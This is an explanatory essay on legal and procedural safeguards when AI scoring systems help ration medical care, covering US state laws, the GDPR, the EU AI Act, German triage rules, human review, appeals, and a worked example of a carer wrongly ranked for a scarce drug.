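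California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse or delay care as medically unnecessary. Any AI system that an insurer uses must base its assessment on the patient's medical history and clinical circumstances, and the state can inspect the system. The law aims to prevent medical mistakes, but it also makes it hard for insurers to use forecasts of a patient's earnings, which are not clinical information.

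Other states have followed with different wording. Texas bars insurers from using an automated system to make all or part of a decision to refuse care. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal personally and use independent judgement. Maryland does not let AI refuse, delay or change care.

These state laws do not protect everyone. Federal law exempts employers from state insurance rules if they pay their workers' medical costs directly, and Medicare law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. The state laws govern whether an insurer can call a treatment unnecessary. In the opening case, both patients need the treatment, and a hospital choosing between them would not be making the kind of decision these laws regulate.

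In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so insurers must still follow these laws unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. The ruling largely prevents companies from avoiding Article 22 by producing only a score and leaving the decision to someone else.

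Article 22 of the GDPR makes exceptions for automated decisions that are authorised by a national law with suitable safeguards, or to which the person explicitly consents. But a dying patient who must accept scoring to be considered for treatment has little real choice about consenting. Britain loosened its version in 2025 but kept tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

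Rules that require human review work only if the reviewer does more than sign. Reviewers need enough time to read the file, as Cigna's batch refusals show, and the authority to change the result, which British liver doctors did not have. They also need the whole medical record and the treating doctor's reasons, because a summary written by the software may omit the fact the software got wrong.

Finally, reviewers should not gain from refusing treatment. Medicare's WISeR pilot does not meet this standard because it pays contractors a share of the savings. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) use the pilot's record in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* to argue for stronger legal limits on automated government decisions. Targets for matching a forecast, like those reported at UnitedHealth, can put similar pressure on reviewers even without a bonus.

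Reviewers are most useful if they reach their own conclusion before they see the software's. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 10 of every 100 patients who qualify for treatment, and a doctor working alone would also wrongly refuse 10. If a refusal requires both to agree, and their mistakes are unrelated, about one patient in 100 is wrongly refused, compared with 10 if the doctor simply follows the software.

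The German triage law of 2022 generally required two doctors, each with at least two years' experience in intensive care, to examine the patients independently and agree. Hospitals also had to document the decision.

### What the patient can do

Patients need to know that a system has scored them before they can challenge the score. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. It also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only systems classified as high-risk, and that classification does not apply to health-care eligibility or emergency triage until December 2027.

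A useful explanation lists the facts that most affected the result, so that the patient can correct any that are wrong. For example, a patient who is told that two missed appointments lowered their score can dispute that record, but a patient who is told only that they do not meet the criteria has nothing specific to dispute. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorization.

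Appeals must be decided while treatment can still help. Medicare Advantage plans must decide urgent requests within 72 hours and urgent appeals within another 72. If the plan still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. California lets patients of most state-regulated plans appeal a refusal to independent doctors, whose decision binds the insurer. Patients can still lose these protections if nobody marks the request as urgent, or if the deadline is counted only from when the insurer considers the file complete.

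Patients also need treatment while they wait. American rules require most private health plans to keep paying for a course of treatment already under way until they decide the patient's internal appeal. The German triage law barred doctors from taking intensive care away from one patient to give it to another, whereas the Swedish guidelines of 2020 allowed this in some cases once a patient had improved. Neither the American nor the German rule helps patients whose treatment has not begun. They need something to keep them alive in the meantime, such as dialysis or an older drug.

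Donated organs last only hours outside the body, so a patient cannot appeal after a hospital has offered a liver to someone else. Transplant patients therefore need to see and challenge their scores while they are on the waiting list.

### One refusal, step by step

Suppose the carer's hospital has 30 courses of a drug for 100 patients, whom it lawfully ranks by expected medical benefit. The carer ranks 34th and has about three weeks to live without the drug. The carer's score is too low because the system treats two missed appointments as a sign that the carer will not complete the treatment. With good safeguards, the hospital could correct the mistake in two days.

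| Time after the refusal | What happens |
|---|---|
| At once | The hospital tells the carer about the ranking and names the missed appointments as the main reason for the low score |
| 6 hours | The carer replies that nobody else could look after the disabled brother on those days |
| 24 hours | A specialist who has not seen the score reads the full record and finds no medical reason to doubt that the carer would complete the treatment |
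| 48 hours | The hospital recalculates everyone's score without missed appointments, and the carer moves up to 27th |
| 72 hours | If the hospital had upheld the refusal, an independent panel would have ruled by now |

The hospital recalculates every score because other patients may also have missed appointments for reasons unrelated to their health. Correcting only the carer's score would leave the mistake in place for everyone who had not complained.

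With only 30 courses of the drug, the correction also moves another patient out of the top 30. That patient needs the same notice and the same chance to appeal, so the hospital should not promise the last few courses until it has decided the appeals. An insurer short of money can correct a mistake by paying for one more treatment, but a hospital short of organs or beds has no extra ones to give.

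The carer's legal rights would depend on the country. Swedish law would provide no appeal against the refusal. The EU's AI Act would not yet guarantee an explanation. In the United States, a Medicare Advantage plan would have to answer an urgent appeal within 72 hours, but the appeal rules concern what the plan covers, so they offer little help to a patient whose hospital has run out of the drug.

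### Cost, delay and biased people

Safeguards use doctors' time, which is also scarce. Spending 20 minutes reviewing each of 10,000 refusals a year would take about 3,300 hours, or the work of roughly two full-time doctors. At $150 an hour, the reviews would cost about $500,000 a year, or $50 per refusal. That is little compared with a $400,000 treatment, but it would nearly double the cost of a $60 blood test. A health system could therefore reserve full review for refusals that threaten a patient's life or could cause lasting harm.

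Delay is harder to justify when other patients are waiting. The German court recognised that doctors often have to decide quickly, and warned lawmakers not to burden hospital staff so heavily that the safeguards defeated their own purpose. Two doctors have no time for a hearing when a patient stops breathing, but a hospital can agree on its criteria, test its software and train its staff before a shortage begins. For expensive drugs, lawmakers could also require that a request count as approved if the insurer misses the deadline, so that delay would cost the insurer money.

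A different objection is that people are biased too. *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?* argues that doctors may exaggerate how ill their patients are to get them a scarce treatment, and that a patient's chances can depend on which doctor they see. Doctors also find it hard to tell patients that rationing has affected their care, so most patients never find out. Software could apply one rule to everybody, tell patients that rationing is taking place and offer a set procedure for appeals. Expert organisations also told the German court that medical staff often misjudge disabled people's quality of life and stereotype them without realising it.

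This is a good reason to audit doctors' decisions with the same tests as software, but human review is still useful. A doctor who works independently will often make different mistakes from the software and can catch some of its errors. The stakes are also higher with software, because a bad formula can affect every patient in a country, not just the patients of one prejudiced doctor. But developers can correct a formula everywhere at once, which nobody can do with doctors' habits. The article advises against relying on algorithms to ration care until the technology has matured substantially.

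The article deliberately takes no position on which principle of rationing is fairest, and it lists social usefulness as one possibility. Its argument for consistency would therefore apply equally to software that ranked patients by economic contribution.

### Correcting errors and forbidding the aim

The carer would still die with these safeguards in place if the hospital ranked patients by predicted economic contribution, openly and with parliament's approval. The notice would give the true reason, a low forecast, and the carer would find the work history correct. A specialist with the authority to change the result and nothing to gain from refusing would spend an hour on the full record and find no error. Auditors would confirm that the forecasts are as accurate for carers as for everyone else. The independent panel would agree within 72 hours that the hospital had applied its formula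 properly.

Every safeguard against error worked, but only a rule about what the hospital may score patients on could have saved the carer. The table shows which current rules might protect someone in the carer's position.

| Rule | Would it stop an accurate, well-reviewed contribution score? |
|---|---|
| AI Act's high-risk duties | Not by themselves, since they mainly govern how an organisation builds and uses the system |
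| GDPR Article 22 | No, if a person genuinely makes the decision |
| American rule on decision support tools | Only if the ranking unlawfully discriminates against a protected group, such as disabled people |
| California's SB 1120 | Probably, when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, but not when a hospital chooses between patients |
| AI Act's ban on social scoring | Probably, unless a valid law makes earnings relevant |
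| Sweden's human-dignity principle | Yes, although a patient could not appeal the decision |

A ban on rationing treatment by predicted economic contribution would still need other safeguards. A hospital could remove earnings from its formula but keep postcodes, and only an audit would show that carers and unemployed people still ranked lower than equally ill patients with jobs. A government that wanted to ration this way could also repeal an ordinary law, but it would find a ban in a constitution or EU law harder to remove.

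A complete ban on considering patients' usefulness would also end priority for people who make vaccines in a pandemic. Lawmakers could instead allow priority for people whose skills are needed to relieve the shortage, for as long as the emergency lasts, and forbid any consideration of earnings, taxes or general productivity.
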